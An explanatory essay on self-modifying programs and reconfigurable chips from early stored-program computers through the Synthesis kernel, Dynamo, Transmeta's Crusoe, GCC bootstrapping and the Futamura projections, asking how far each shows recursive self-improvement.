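# Self-modifying hardware and software of the 1990s and 2000s, and what they show about recursive self-improvement

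## What it means for a machine to modify or improve itself

Self-modifying machines change their own instructions or circuits while they run. Programs have done this since computers first stored programs in memory, and in the 1980s manufacturers began selling chips whose circuits users could change. During the 1990s and 2000s, researchers in universities and companies used both software and these chips to build systems that adjusted themselves. Some wrote operating systems that regenerated parts of their own code to run faster. Others wrote small programs that copied themselves and mutated inside a simulated computer, or learning programs that edited their own learning rules. Still others had a computer find working circuits by trial and selection on a physical chip.

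Besides faster programs and cheaper chips, some of these researchers hoped for *recursive self-improvement*, in which a machine's improvements can include improvements to its own ability to improve, so that each round helps produce the next. If the early systems did this even weakly, they are evidence about how the process starts and where it stalls. To decide whether they did, we need to know how a machine can change itself and to define improvement strictly enough to exclude trivial cases.

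### Programs that overwrite their own instructions

Nearly every computer today keeps its program and its data in the same memory, an arrangement that John von Neumann and his collaborators set out in 1945 in the design of a computer called EDVAC. The memory is a row of numbered cells. A cell can contain a number, or it can contain an instruction, and an instruction is also just a pattern of bits: one part gives the operation ("add"), another gives the address of the cell to use. As the University of Vermont's *Stored program paradigm* (2025) explains, a program can therefore be changed, moved or generated by another program like any other data. (What exactly "stored program" means is a vexed matter. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, call the confusion endemic and propose three narrower terms.)

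Early programmers had little choice but to write *self-modifying code*, which changes its own machine instructions while it runs. Suppose a program must add up a hundred numbers stored in cells 200 to 299. Instead of writing a hundred addition instructions, the programmer writes one, "add the contents of cell 200", followed by a few more that fetch that instruction as if it were a number, add 1 to it and put it back. On the next pass, the instruction reads "add the contents of cell 201". The program repeats this until it has added all hundred numbers.

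In the 1945 design, programs had to modify their own instructions to loop, branch conditionally or step through a matrix, according to a historian's note in *Message from Len Shustek re Stored Program*, a posting to a mailing list on the history of computing. They could change only the address part of an instruction. Von Neumann's group later dropped that restriction, and Alan Turing's 1946 description of another early computer, the ACE, did not include it either.

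Hardware designers then removed most of the need for programs to rewrite their own instructions. An *index register*, which the computer builders at Manchester made famous, is a small separate store whose contents the hardware adds to an address when the address is used. The instruction in memory stays "add the contents of the cell at 200 plus the index", and the program counts the index up from 0 to 99. Conditional branch instructions removed another reason for rewriting code. Self-modification still had drawbacks, because a running program that no longer matches its printed listing is hard to debug, and two users cannot safely share one copy of it. The University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers* describes self-alteration as a simple necessity on primitive machines and as rare today.

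### Chips that take their wiring from memory

For a long time only software could change in this way, because a chip's circuits were permanently fixed at the factory. The *field-programmable gate array*, or FPGA, made circuits changeable too. It is a grid of small logic cells set in a mesh of wires. *From Configurable Circuits to Bio-Inspired Systems* (Sipper, Sanchez and colleagues) lists three things a user can set: the function each cell computes, the connections between cells, and the inputs and outputs. A memory on the chip controls all three. Each bit in that memory sets one detail, such as whether a switch between two wires is open or closed. Engineers call these the *configuration bits* and the full file of them a *bitstream*. Loading a different bitstream into the same chip produces a different circuit.

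An ordinary processor repeatedly fetches, decodes and executes instructions. An FPGA loads its configuration once and then operates as the configured circuit, which can be much faster. Sipper and his colleagues at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne describe SPYDER, an FPGA-based coprocessor that ran the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells. SPYDER updated 115 million cells a second at a clock rate of 8 MHz, while a conventional microSPARC machine at 85 MHz updated 6.5 million.

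In SPYDER, a person and a compiler chose the configuration before the task began. Sipper and colleagues call this static use, as opposed to dynamic use, in which the configuration may change during the task. They give two reasons for dynamic use. One is adaptation, for instance when a robot enters unfamiliar surroundings. The other is to remove the human designer entirely, which requires another source of designs.

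### A genetic algorithm in eight bits

The usual source was the *genetic algorithm*, one of a family of programs that "mimic the processes of biological evolution" (Mitchell, 1995, *Genetic Algorithms*). It keeps a population of candidate bit strings, scores them, and makes the next population by copying, mixing and mutating the better ones.

In many FPGAs a cell is a lookup table. A cell with three inputs can receive eight combinations of 0 and 1 (000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111), and one configuration bit sets its output for each. Suppose the goal is a majority voter, a cell that outputs 1 when at least two of its inputs are 1. The correct string is 00010111, but the algorithm is given only a *fitness function*, a formula that scores a candidate's behaviour. Here the score is the number of input combinations, out of eight, for which the cell gives the correct output. Four starting strings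 might score as follows.

| Candidate | String | Correct outputs | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00110110 | 6 | 30% |
| B | 10010011 | 6 | 30% |
| C | 11010101 | 5 | 25% |
| D | 01101011 | 3 | 15% |

The program chooses parents at random, with each string's chance proportional to its score. *A Simple Genetic Algorithm*, a set of teaching notes from TJHSST, compares this to spinning a weighted roulette wheel. A and B are each twice as likely to be picked as D. If the program picks A and B, *crossover* cuts both at the same random place and swaps the tails. A cut after the second bit gives one child with A's first two bits and B's last six, 00010011, which scores 7. The other child, 10110110, scores 5. *Mutation* then flips an occasional bit at random. Flipping the sixth bit of the better child gives 00010111, which has a perfect score of 8. Flipping any other bit of that child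 instead would lower its score to 6.

Eight bits give only 256 possible strings, so trying them all would be quicker than using a genetic algorithm. A circuit with 1,000 configuration bits has about 10^301 possible configurations, far too many to try. A genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to succeed there either. *Quo Vadis Evolvable Hardware?*, a survey article from the same research movement, claims only that such an algorithm may eventually find an acceptable solution.

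*Evolvable hardware* consists of reconfigurable circuits whose configuration comes from a search of this kind. In *intrinsic evolution*, the experimenter loads every candidate into the physical chip and measures its behavior there, instead of simulating it.

### Changing, improving at a task, and improving the improver

Of the examples so far, the EDVAC-style loop changes itself constantly without getting better at anything. Someone even has to restore the original address before it can run again.

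The genetic algorithm produces something better, a logic cell that votes correctly, but its selection rule, mutation rate and fitness function stay the same throughout. The *improver* is the part of a system that proposes changes and decides which to keep. The *evaluator* is whatever determines whether a change was an improvement, such as a test, a score, a proof or a person. Here the configuration improves, but the improver and the evaluator do not change.

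Ordinary learning programs are like this too. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 played better as it gained experience, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a learning system rather than a self-improving one, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. The distinction is sound, although the label is debatable, since the program did improve through its own play.

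A machine can contain the procedure that improves it and still be unable to change that procedure. *Quo Vadis Evolvable Hardware?* describes the Firefly machine, a board of FPGA chips with 56 cells in a row. Each cell had an eight-bit rule table that determined its next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The task was to evolve rule tables that made all the cells flash on and off together from any starting pattern. Scoring, selection, crossover and mutation all ran on the board, with no outside computer, about 1,000 times faster than a simulation on a high-performance workstation. This evolutionary procedure could change the rule tables but had no way to modify itself.

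A machine that improves how it learns is doing something different from one that only gets better at a task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that learns to grasp. Practice makes the robot better at grasping. If the robot also detects that its practice has included too few slipping objects, changes how it collects experience, and uses the new method in later training, it has changed the process that produces its skill. A few early projects tried to do this directly, including Eurisko, a 1980s program that rewrote its own rules of thumb, and the Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps.

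Scores can rise because a system has improved or because the process that improves it has, so the two are easily confused. A learner can keep getting better for a long time while the process that improves it stays fixed. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) therefore argues that evidence of a better product cannot replace evidence of a better process.

### Good's argument

The idea that improvements in machines could lead to further improvements predates these systems. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1959, according to Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and gave it its best-known form in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent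 machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, so the systems of the 1990s came at the end of his forecast period.

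Good's definition starts from a machine that is already better than every human engineer at engineering, and no system of the 1990s came near that. Those systems are relevant to his argument only if the loop of self-improvement can start at a much lower level, with a program that outdoes people at one small part of its own design.

An explosion also does not follow merely from each machine designing a better one. Let *c* be a machine's skill at designing machines, and let *g*(*c*) be the skill of the best machine it can design. Good's chain requires *g*(*c*) > *c* at every step. But suppose the first redesign adds 1 unit of skill, the next adds 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, yet the total gain never reaches 2. A runaway requires gains that do not shrink too fast. That cannot be established just by observing that machine design is an intellectual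 activity, so for any real system the size of successive gains has to be measured.

The argument does not require a machine to edit itself. Good's machine designs another machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states explicitly that the feedback can run through a research arrangement of AI systems, people, automated tests and computers, without any single program rewriting its own code. A program that helps engineers build its successor could therefore count, while one that repeatedly rewrites its own instructions, like the EDVAC loop, might not.

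### A working test and four questions

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces one definition of *recursive self-improvement* to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007, under which it increases a system's ability to improve, not just its performance at a task. This is the sense that matters for the early systems. Each change that the system keeps must make it better at producing the next one.

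"Capacity to improve" is hard to observe directly. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more usable test, which is whether a modification that the system retains changes how the next improvement comes about. The survey classes FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems of the 2020s that repeatedly generate computer programs, score them and keep the good ones, as direct precursors of recursive self-improvement rather than full instances, because the outer rules for proposing, selecting and scoring stay largely fixed. By the same reasoning, the eight-bit genetic algorithm fails the test.

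Passing the test shows that a change reached the improver, but not that the change helped, since a program can make itself a worse learner. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a comparison that would settle this. The improved improver generates two versions of its own next revision from the same new material, one with its acquired knowledge and one without access to it. The gain can be attributed to recursion only if the revision made with that knowledge beats both the one made without it and the improver it started from.

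That is a demanding standard to apply to old experiments. Four plainer questions can be put to any of them, whatever the authors measured:

- What does the system change?
- What makes the change?
- What judges the result?
- Does the change reach the improver?

It is as important to ask what judges an improvement as what makes it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines self-improvement relative to an evaluator, on the grounds that "better" has no meaning without one. The machines above have quite different evaluators.

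| System | What changes | What makes the change | What judges the result | Does the change reach the improver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDVAC-style loop | The address in one instruction | The program itself | Nothing | It has no improver |
| Eight-bit genetic algorithm | Configuration bits | Crossover and mutation | A fitness function that a person wrote | No |
| Firefly | 56 rule tables | An evolutionary procedure on the same board | A fixed measure of synchrony | No |
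| Good's ultraintelligent machine | The design of the next machine | The present machine | Left open in the argument | Yes, by assumption |

The last column will not always be a clear yes or no. Suppose the eight-bit string gains two extra bits that set its own mutation rate. Selection can now act on those bits too, and if strings with a well-chosen rate leave more good descendants, that rate spreads through the population. A kept change has then altered how the next one comes about, so the program passes the test as Niu and colleagues word it. But it can choose among only four mutation rates, and the roulette wheel, the crossover and the fitness function stay as the programmer wrote them. For a system like this, the useful questions are how much of the improver a change can reach and how soon the system runs out of things there to improve.

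## Operating systems and processors that rewrite running code

In the 1990s, researchers who had programs rewrite machine code mostly wanted software to run faster. A general-purpose routine has to test for every case it might meet, although most of the results are already known in any one situation. A system that writes code while a program is running can produce a shorter routine for that situation. Synthesis, an operating system from Columbia University (1988 to 1992), generated code in this way. Dynamo, from Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, applied a related method to finished programs. In 2000, Transmeta released a processor that needed such a method to run ordinary software.

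### Made-to-order code in the Synthesis kernel

Synthesis was a *kernel*, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and serves requests from other programs. Alexia Massalin, who then published as Henry Massalin, wrote it under Calton Pu's supervision. Massalin (1992), in *Synthesis*, traces the project to an annoyance with the first Unix workstations, which could not keep a single serial line busy at full speed. Characters were half a millisecond apart, so a machine running about a million instructions a second had time for some 500 instructions per character, which should have been plenty to fetch one from a queue.

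In *The Synthesis Kernel*, Pu, Massalin and Ioannidis (1988) traced the call that reads from a file in 4.3 BSD, a Unix of the time, and counted more than 500 lines of C. Much of this was validity checks and case distinctions, because the same code had to serve many kinds of file and device. Every read repeated this work. The Synthesis kernel did most of it once, when the program opened the file, and then generated a read routine for that file alone. A typical routine executed 20 to 30 machine instructions.

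Pu and colleagues call this method *factoring invariants*. Suppose generating a special routine takes time *c*, each call to it takes time *s*, and each call to the general routine takes time *g*. Over *m* calls, generation saves time when *c* + *ms* < *mg*, or *m* > *c*/(*g* − *s*). Massalin and Pu (1989) report in *Threads and Input/Output in the Synthesis Kernel* that generation took about 20 microseconds for the simplest device. If each call then saves 5 microseconds, the program recovers the generation time after four calls.

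The generator was this fast because it did almost no analysis at run time. Massalin prepared *templates*, fragments of finished machine code with holes for values not yet known. One of her examples is the expression A×A + A×B + B×B, where B is fixed but its value isn't known until the program runs. The expression can be reduced in advance to A×(A + C1) + C2, where C1 is B and C2 is B×B. If B turns out to be 4, the generator copies the template and writes 4 and 16 into the holes. The resulting code does one multiplication instead of three. If a test depends only on fixed values, the generator evaluates it once and copies only the branch that applies.

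*Collapsing layers* removes boundaries that exist only for the designers' convenience. In Synthesis, one module took raw characters from the keyboard and another interpreted the erase key. The design connected them with a channel, but at start-up the kernel replaced the channel with a direct procedure call.

*Executable data structures* put code inside the data. An operating system switches the processor among *threads*, separate streams of execution, many times a second. Normally, a central routine looks up which thread comes next. In Synthesis, each entry in the list of waiting threads contained the instructions for saving and reloading that thread's registers. The saving code ended with a jump to the next entry's loading code, so switching threads didn't require a central routine.

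This switching code could also change with a thread's behaviour. Saving the registers of the floating-point coprocessor took about 10 microseconds, nearly as long as the rest of the switch, and most threads never used them. The kernel therefore gave each new thread a short switching routine that ignored the coprocessor. A thread's first floating-point instruction triggered a trap, and the kernel then generated a longer routine for that thread.

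### What the SunOS comparison measured

To compare Synthesis with a commercial system, Massalin and Pu slowed their experimental computer, the Quamachine, until it resembled a Sun 3/160 workstation. They set its Motorola 68020 processor to 16 MHz and added a delay to each memory access. They compiled and timed the test programs on the Sun under SunOS 3.5, Sun's version of Unix. The same binaries ran on Synthesis through a layer that translated SunOS calls.

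| Test program | SunOS, seconds | Synthesis, seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure computation | 20.3 | 21.42 | 0.95 |
| Pipe, 1 byte at a time | 10.0 | 0.18 | 56 |
| Pipe, 1,024 bytes at a time | 15.1 | 2.42 | 6.2 |
| Pipe, 4,096 bytes at a time | 37.9 | 9.64 | 3.9 |
| Reading and writing a file | 20.6 | 2.91 | 7.1 |
| Opening and closing the null device | 17.8 | 0.69 | 26 |
| Opening and closing a terminal | 42.6 | 0.88 | 48 |

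The first program makes almost no use of the kernel, so it mainly compares the hardware, and its results suggest that the two machines were well matched. Synthesis ran it about 5% slower, but Massalin and Pu later learned that the Sun really ran at 16.7 MHz, which would account for the gap.

The largest gains came where nearly all of the work was overhead. A *pipe* is a channel for passing data between programs, and sending a single byte through one takes a lot of checking and very little copying. The speed-up was 56 times for one byte but 3.9 times for 4,096 bytes, where copying takes up more of the total. Most programs would have gained much less than either figure. A program that spends a tenth of its time in kernel calls would run only 1.11 times as fast if those calls took no time at all.

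The ratios also don't isolate the effect of generating code. Massalin had written a new kernel in assembly language, with lock-free queues and a scheduler that adjusted each thread's share of the processor to how fast data flowed through it. Massalin and Pu credit that scheduler with part of the 56-fold result. The kernel also had no virtual memory at the time and kept all its files in main memory, although they argue that SunOS must have had the test files in memory too.

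In a better-controlled test in the thesis, Massalin compared three versions of the routine that handled interrupts from a sound device, which arrived 44,100 times a second. One was in C, one was in assembly, and the kernel generated the third. With only the CD input active, the generated version was more than twice as fast as her best hand-written assembly and almost five times as fast as the C version. It was faster than the assembly because it contained code only for the active channel and didn't have to check whether each of the three sound channels was in use. When another channel started, the kernel rewrote the routine. The advantage shrank as more channels became active, because overhead then made up less of the running time.

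This is good evidence that generated code can beat expert hand-written code at a narrow job, but it comes from the inventor's own tests. A reader commenting on Regehr's *It's Time for a Modern Synthesis Kernel* (2019) says that Massalin never published the code. Without the code, nobody else can determine how much each technique contributed.

The generator stayed as Massalin had written it. She used it only where the possible reductions were clear before the kernel ran, and the programmer decided which routines to copy out in full. The kernel did not time its new routines or discard slow ones, so the programmer alone judged, beforehand, whether a rewrite was worthwhile.

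In the thesis, Massalin also proposes treating code generation as another function to optimise, so that the same method produces specialised code generators. This is closer to recursive self-improvement, but the specialisation happens when someone builds the system, and the routines that the kernel generates later contribute nothing to it.

Massalin changed the generator herself when it needed changing. After she moved Synthesis to a Sony workstation, some devices froze. Ordinary kernels access a device through a procedure call, which incidentally gives the device time to recover between accesses. Synthesis had optimised that call away, leaving two accesses in consecutive instructions. She found the cause and altered the generator to insert instructions that do nothing between accesses.

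### Dynamo and the hot path

Synthesis depended on an author who knew which values would stay fixed. Finished machine code doesn't include that information, and a compiler may never have seen the whole program. Bruening (2004) points out in *Efficient, Transparent, and Comprehensive Runtime Code Manipulation* that modern applications load some of their modules and generate some of their code only while they run.

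Vasanth Bala, Evelyn Duesterwald and Sanjeev Banerjia described Dynamo in 2000. It was designed to make ordinary programs for HP's PA-8000 processor run faster on that same processor, with no help from the programmer or the compiler. Since the programs could already run at full speed without it, Dynamo had to save more time than its own work took.

Dynamo began by interpreting the program, which means reading each instruction and carrying out its effect in software. This is slow, but it let Dynamo count how often the program jumped backwards to a given address, usually the start of a loop. After 50 jumps to the same address, Dynamo recorded the instructions that the program executed next and treated that path as typical. Busy loops mostly repeat the same path, so one sample was usually a good guess, and it took much less computation than counting every possible path.

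Dynamo then copied the path into a *code cache*, a reserved area of memory, as one straight run of instructions called a fragment. This removed the jumps along the path and put the bodies of called procedures in line with the code around them. A quick pass removed loads and calculations whose results were already available. The fragment had an exit wherever the program might leave the path.

At first each exit led back to the interpreter. Once Dynamo had a fragment for the destination, it patched the exit to jump directly there. A program with a small set of busy loops soon spent nearly all its time in linked fragments.

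Some programs never settle down in this way and keep moving to new paths, so Dynamo would keep copying code that rarely runs again. It therefore monitored how fast it was creating fragments. When the rate rose suddenly, the program had probably entered a new phase, so Dynamo emptied the cache and started collecting again. If the rate stayed too high, Dynamo stopped and let the original program run directly on the processor.

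Bala and his colleagues tested Dynamo on SPECint95, a standard set of benchmark programs. On average, programs compiled at the basic optimisation level of HP's compiler ran about as fast under Dynamo as programs compiled at the highest level, -O4, ran without it. The largest speedups were more than 20%.

Code that a compiler has already optimised can still get faster because the compiler works from the program's text and has to allow for every path through it. Dynamo tracked the path the program was taking, so it could place instructions that ran in sequence next to each other in memory, even when they came from different procedures or separately loaded libraries. The processor then took fewer jumps and made better use of its instruction cache. A compiler can get part of this benefit from a recorded trial run if the real run resembles the trial.

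Dynamo is hard to classify under Niu and colleagues' proposed test of whether a kept change affects how the next one comes about. Earlier rewrites influenced later ones, because Dynamo looked for new fragments at the exits of existing ones, among other places. But they didn't make Dynamo better at rewriting. The threshold of 50 and the optimisation pass stayed the same, and Dynamo didn't optimise its own code. It also never measured whether a fragment was faster than the code it replaced. Instead, it used the rate of fragment creation as a proxy, under a rule that its designers had chosen.

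### Transmeta's Crusoe

Transmeta's Crusoe processor could not run programs for Intel-compatible PCs directly because it had its own instruction set, in which one long instruction could hold up to four operations for simultaneous execution. A layer called Code Morphing Software ran these programs by interpreting them at first and counting which parts ran often. It then translated those parts into the chip's own instructions and stored the results for reuse. Transmeta could make a smaller chip that used less power because software did the scheduling that Intel did in circuitry.

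The translator could also recover from wrong assumptions. When it reordered instructions, it assumed, for example, that two memory accesses would not conflict. The hardware kept a copy of the last safe state, and if an assumption failed, the processor returned to that state and ran the code more conservatively. After repeated failures in the same place, the software made a new translation with fewer assumptions. This gave the system more of an evaluator than Synthesis had, because failures at run time led it to change the code. But people had written the response to each kind of failure, and the translator itself improved only when Transmeta's engineers wrote a better one.

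Crusoe was sold in light laptops from Sony, Fujitsu and others. Its speed disappointed buyers, and Intel responded with its own low-power chips. Transmeta shifted from selling processors to licensing its technology in 2005 and received a patent settlement from Intel in 2007. Novafora bought the company in 2009. Crusoe's translation worked well enough to run PC software, but the chip had to compete with processors that could run the same software without translation.

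### Caches, protection and debugging

Processors keep recently used instructions in a small, fast memory, the *instruction cache*, and many are designed on the assumption that instructions never change. If a program overwrites its code in main memory, the processor may keep executing the old version from the cache. To prevent this, the program has to flush the cache, which takes time, and then runs slowly until the cache refills.

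The time this flush takes hardly matters for a read routine that a program uses thousands of times. It matters more for code that changes almost as often as it runs, such as Synthesis's executable data structures. Massalin avoided the flush in the important cases by placing code in memory so that fetching the next instruction would push out the stale one. She says the trick is neither general nor portable.

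Memory protection is a further constraint, because anyone who can write into executable memory can take over a machine. Synthesis kept its generated kernel code in pages that user programs could not access. Programs could call these routines only by number, through a table, and the kernel never generated a read routine for a file that the program had no right to read. Present-day systems are stricter. By default, OpenBSD does not allow memory to be writable and executable at the same time, and Apple bars most third-party iPhone apps from generating machine code.

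Generated code is hard to debug, as the early self-modifying programs were. For a long time, a bug in the Synthesis assembler caused the thread switch to save only one floating-point register instead of all eight. Few programs used floating point, so the bug went unnoticed, and Massalin had to correct switching times in earlier papers. Code generators can also interfere with each other. Regehr heard from a VMware employee that early versions of Windows, which generated graphics code as they ran, conflicted with VMware's code generator.

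The method has probably stayed out of large kernels mainly because it is hard to decide which values will stay constant. Regehr found that writing one byte to a pipe took about 3,900 instructions in the Linux of 2019, so there is plenty to remove. When he traced the call by hand, he found values that are constant in practice but that a compiler cannot recognize as constant, so programmers would have to label them. Other values are constant only temporarily. For example, a program with one thread can skip certain locks, but if it starts a second thread, the kernel must find and discard every routine that relied on there being only one. Massalin could design her kernel with these problems in mind, while Linux had been developed without considering them. Another reader of Regehr's essay reports having built a related system for Linux, which recompiled the busiest paths and inserted them into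 the running kernel, but the gains weren't large enough for him to continue.

### Run-time compilation in 2025 and 2026

Outside the kernel, compiling code while it runs is now routine. Web browsers do it for JavaScript, and Java systems have done it since the 1990s. Apple's Rosetta 2 and Microsoft's Prism still use Transmeta's approach to run programs written for Intel-compatible processors on ARM chips. Linux also compiles small programs that users load into the kernel for jobs such as filtering network traffic, but only after a checker verifies that they are safe.

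An experimental run-time compiler in CPython, the standard version of Python, also uses templates like Massalin's. It copies prepared fragments of machine code and fills in their holes. A large conventional compiler makes the fragments when developers build Python. In version 3.14, released in October 2025, the run-time compiler was off by default, and its developers reported that it made programs anywhere from 10% slower to 20% faster.

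Since JDK 25, released in September 2025, Java can record which parts of a program are busiest during a trial run and save that record for later runs. The compiler can then start optimising those parts at once, but its methods stay the same until its developers release a new version.

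## Compilers that are used to improve themselves

A compiler translates a program's source text into machine code. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own source text, and if it optimises the code it produces, it can make itself faster. The idea is about as old as compilers. *The Genesis of Mix* (Sestoft and Søndergaard, 2024) mentions Corrado Böhm's 1952 doctoral thesis, which contained a compiler written in the language it translated. Unlike Dynamo, a self-compiling compiler optimises its own code. It is the clearest case of an improver applied to itself, and it is simple enough that we can work out exactly how far the improvement goes.

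### Three builds of the GNU compiler

GCC, the GNU project's free compiler, normally builds itself three times when someone installs it from source. The person installing it needs the new source code and an older compiler that already runs on the machine.

1. The old compiler translates the new source into a working compiler, stage 1. Stage 1 translates programs by the new rules, but its own machine code is the old compiler's work.
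2. Stage 1 translates the same source again and produces stage 2.
3. Stage 2 translates the same source once more and produces stage 3.

The build then compares stages 2 and 3, which should be identical. Stage 1 and stage 2 contain different machine code because different compilers made them, but both carry out the instructions in the new source, so they should turn the same input into the same output. Stage 2 is what stage 1 produces from the new source, and stage 3 is what stage 2 produces from it, so the two must match. A stage 4 would match them too, because the compiler has reached a *fixed point*, where applying the procedure again changes nothing. GCC's installation manual says that a mismatch normally means stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is a potentially serious bug.

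Suppose the new source contains an optimiser that makes any program 1.5 times as fast, the old compiler had nothing like it, and the stage 1 compiler takes 90 seconds to do a build.

| Compiler doing the work | Who made its machine code | Time for one build |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | The old compiler, without the optimiser | 90 seconds |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1, with the optimiser | 60 seconds |
| Stage 3 | Stage 2, with the optimiser | 60 seconds |

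Stage 2 finishes sooner than stage 1 but removes no further waste, because it applies the same rules to the same text. The optimiser can remove only certain kinds of waste, and stage 1 already removed all the waste that the new rules cover. For the next builds to take 40 seconds and then 27, each round would have to remove another third of the running time.

The comparison doesn't measure speed. A new optimiser that slowed every program down would pass, as long as it did so consistently. A compiler that mistranslates a feature its own source never uses would also pass. To get below 60 seconds, someone has to edit *S* and decide whether the edit was an improvement.

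GCC can improve itself a little further by using information that isn't in its source. In a *profiled bootstrap*, the build first makes a version of the compiler that counts how often it takes each branch. This version compiles GCC's own source as a training run, and a final build uses the counts to arrange the compiler's code. In experiments with GCC 3.3 on x86 processors, the resulting compiler compiled C programs about 7% faster. Repeating the process should add very little, because a compiler built from the same source takes the same branches when it compiles the same training material.

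### The Futamura projections

The Synthesis kernel generated a short read routine once it knew which file a program had opened. *Partial evaluation* generalises this technique. A partial evaluator, or specialiser, takes a program and part of its input and produces a new program that needs only the rest of the input. The new program can be faster than the original, though it is sometimes larger. *MIX* (Jones, Sestoft and Søndergaard, 1989) gives the example of a routine that computes *x* to the power *n* by repeated squaring and multiplication. If *n* is 5, the specialiser can carry out every test and loop that depends on *n*, which leaves only *x* × (*x*²)².

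Call the specialiser *mix*. Its definition is that if *r* = *mix*(*p*, *a*), then *r*(*b*) = *p*(*a*, *b*) for every *b*. The Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura saw in 1971 what happens when *p* is an interpreter, whose two inputs are another program's source and that program's data. He later took the idea further, and the three resulting equations carry his name:

- *target* = *mix*(*interpreter*, *source*)
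- *compiler* = *mix*(*mix*, *interpreter*)
- *cogen* = *mix*(*mix*, *mix*)

In the first, the specialiser does all the interpreter's work that depends only on the source. What remains is a program that takes the data and gives the same answers as the source would, so *mix* has compiled the source. In the second, *mix* specialises its own text to one interpreter. By the definition, the result turns any *source* into *mix*(*interpreter*, *source*), which is the target program, so the result is a compiler. In the third, *mix* specialises its own text to *mix* itself. The result, *cogen*, turns any interpreter into a compiler, so it is a compiler generator.

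Several groups knew the equations in the 1970s, but nobody had a specialiser that could do this usefully. Neil Jones at the University of Copenhagen set out to build one in December 1983, with Søndergaard and later Sestoft, and hoped to show it at a conference the following month. The first versions either ran forever or produced nothing useful, and one filled the department's disk. The group began calling each new design TOUPE, for "Tomorrow's Outdated Useless Partial Evaluator".

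Part of the trouble was that *mix*, when it specialised itself to an interpreter, had no information about which input would come first. A compiler receives the source program before the data, but *mix* had to generate a program that could also handle the data arriving first. In the second half of 1984 the group began marking programs in advance to show which values would be known early, and self-application worked. Jones and colleagues report that without this marking the generated compilers were typically about a hundred times larger. They also found that adding more powerful transformations to *mix* often made self-application far too slow, because in self-application *mix* is both the program doing the work and the program being worked on.

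They timed Mix on a VAX 785, using an interpreter for a tiny language and a test program that computed 5⁵ by a deliberately laborious method.

| Task | Slower way | Faster way | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test program | Interpreter, 21.82 s | Target program, 2.70 s | 8.1 |
| Compile the test program | *mix*, 1.42 s | Generated compiler, 0.60 s | 2.4 |
| Make the compiler | *mix*, 15.68 s | *cogen*, 7.12 s | 2.2 |
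| Make *cogen* | *mix*, 72.34 s | *cogen*, 49.60 s | 1.5 |

In each row the two methods produce the same result, so only the time differs. Making *cogen* with *mix* takes 72 seconds and then saves about 8.6 seconds on each compiler, so it saves time overall from the ninth compiler on. The last row is the GCC example again, with measured figures. Self-application reduces the time from 72 seconds to 50. The new *cogen* is identical to the old one, so the next round also takes 50 seconds.

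The last row also amounts to a fourth application, which gives nothing new. Since *cogen* is *mix*(*mix*, *mix*), running it on *mix* gives *mix*(*mix*, *mix*), which is *cogen*. Futamura could hardly imagine a fifth projection, because nothing would be left to specialise with respect to. The Copenhagen group nicknamed the fourth projection "the mixpoint".

A cleverer specialiser can't escape this. *Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?* (Glück, 2009) proves that every compiler generator made by the third projection reproduces itself, however strong or weak the specialiser is. Even a specialiser that only stored the known input next to the original program would reach the same kind of fixed point. A better specialiser makes the single gain larger. Glück cites a speed-up of 8.3 for the last row's task with FCL-mix, a specialiser for a small imperative language.

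The series changes again if a programmer writes a better specialiser and gives it to the old *cogen*, which then produces a different compiler generator. Giving the new specialiser to that generator, and then to the next one it produces, yields exactly what the new specialiser would have made by specialising itself to itself. A fourth round gives the same result as the third. Glück notes that the outcome depends only on the last three specialisers used. *An experiment with the fourth Futamura projection* describes how he used an existing tool called Unmix to turn two specialisers into two new compiler generators. The fourth projection is therefore useful to programmers, but they still have to write the specialisers.

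Even the first gain is limited. Jones and colleagues expected partial evaluation to speed programs up by a constant factor, sometimes a large one, and thought it unlikely to replace a slow algorithm with one whose advantage grows with problem size.

### Jalapeño

GCC compiles itself before anyone uses it. IBM's Jalapeño was a *virtual machine* for Java, a program that runs other programs written in that language. It compiled those programs while they ran, so the speed of its compiler directly affected users. Most Java virtual machines were written in C or C++, but researchers at IBM's Watson laboratory wrote Jalapeño in Java, including its optimising compiler. They released it in 2001 under a new name. The release notice, *Jikes RVM*, describes it as self-hosted, because its Java code runs on itself without a second virtual machine.

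To get it started, the developers ran the compiler on an ordinary Java system and saved the result as a ready-made memory image. This let the optimiser optimise its own code along with the rest of the virtual machine. It could also merge parts of the virtual machine, such as the memory allocation routine, into a user's program.

Jalapeño's first compiler was quick but produced slow code. The optimising compiler took much longer, but its code typically ran several times as fast. While a program ran, the system sampled it to find which methods (Java's procedures) were busy, and estimated whether optimising each one would save more time than it took. If a method is likely to run for another 2 seconds and optimising it would halve that, the saving is 1 second. Optimising isn't worthwhile if compiling takes 1.2 seconds, but it is if the optimiser has made itself 1.5 times as fast, because compiling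 then takes 0.8 seconds.

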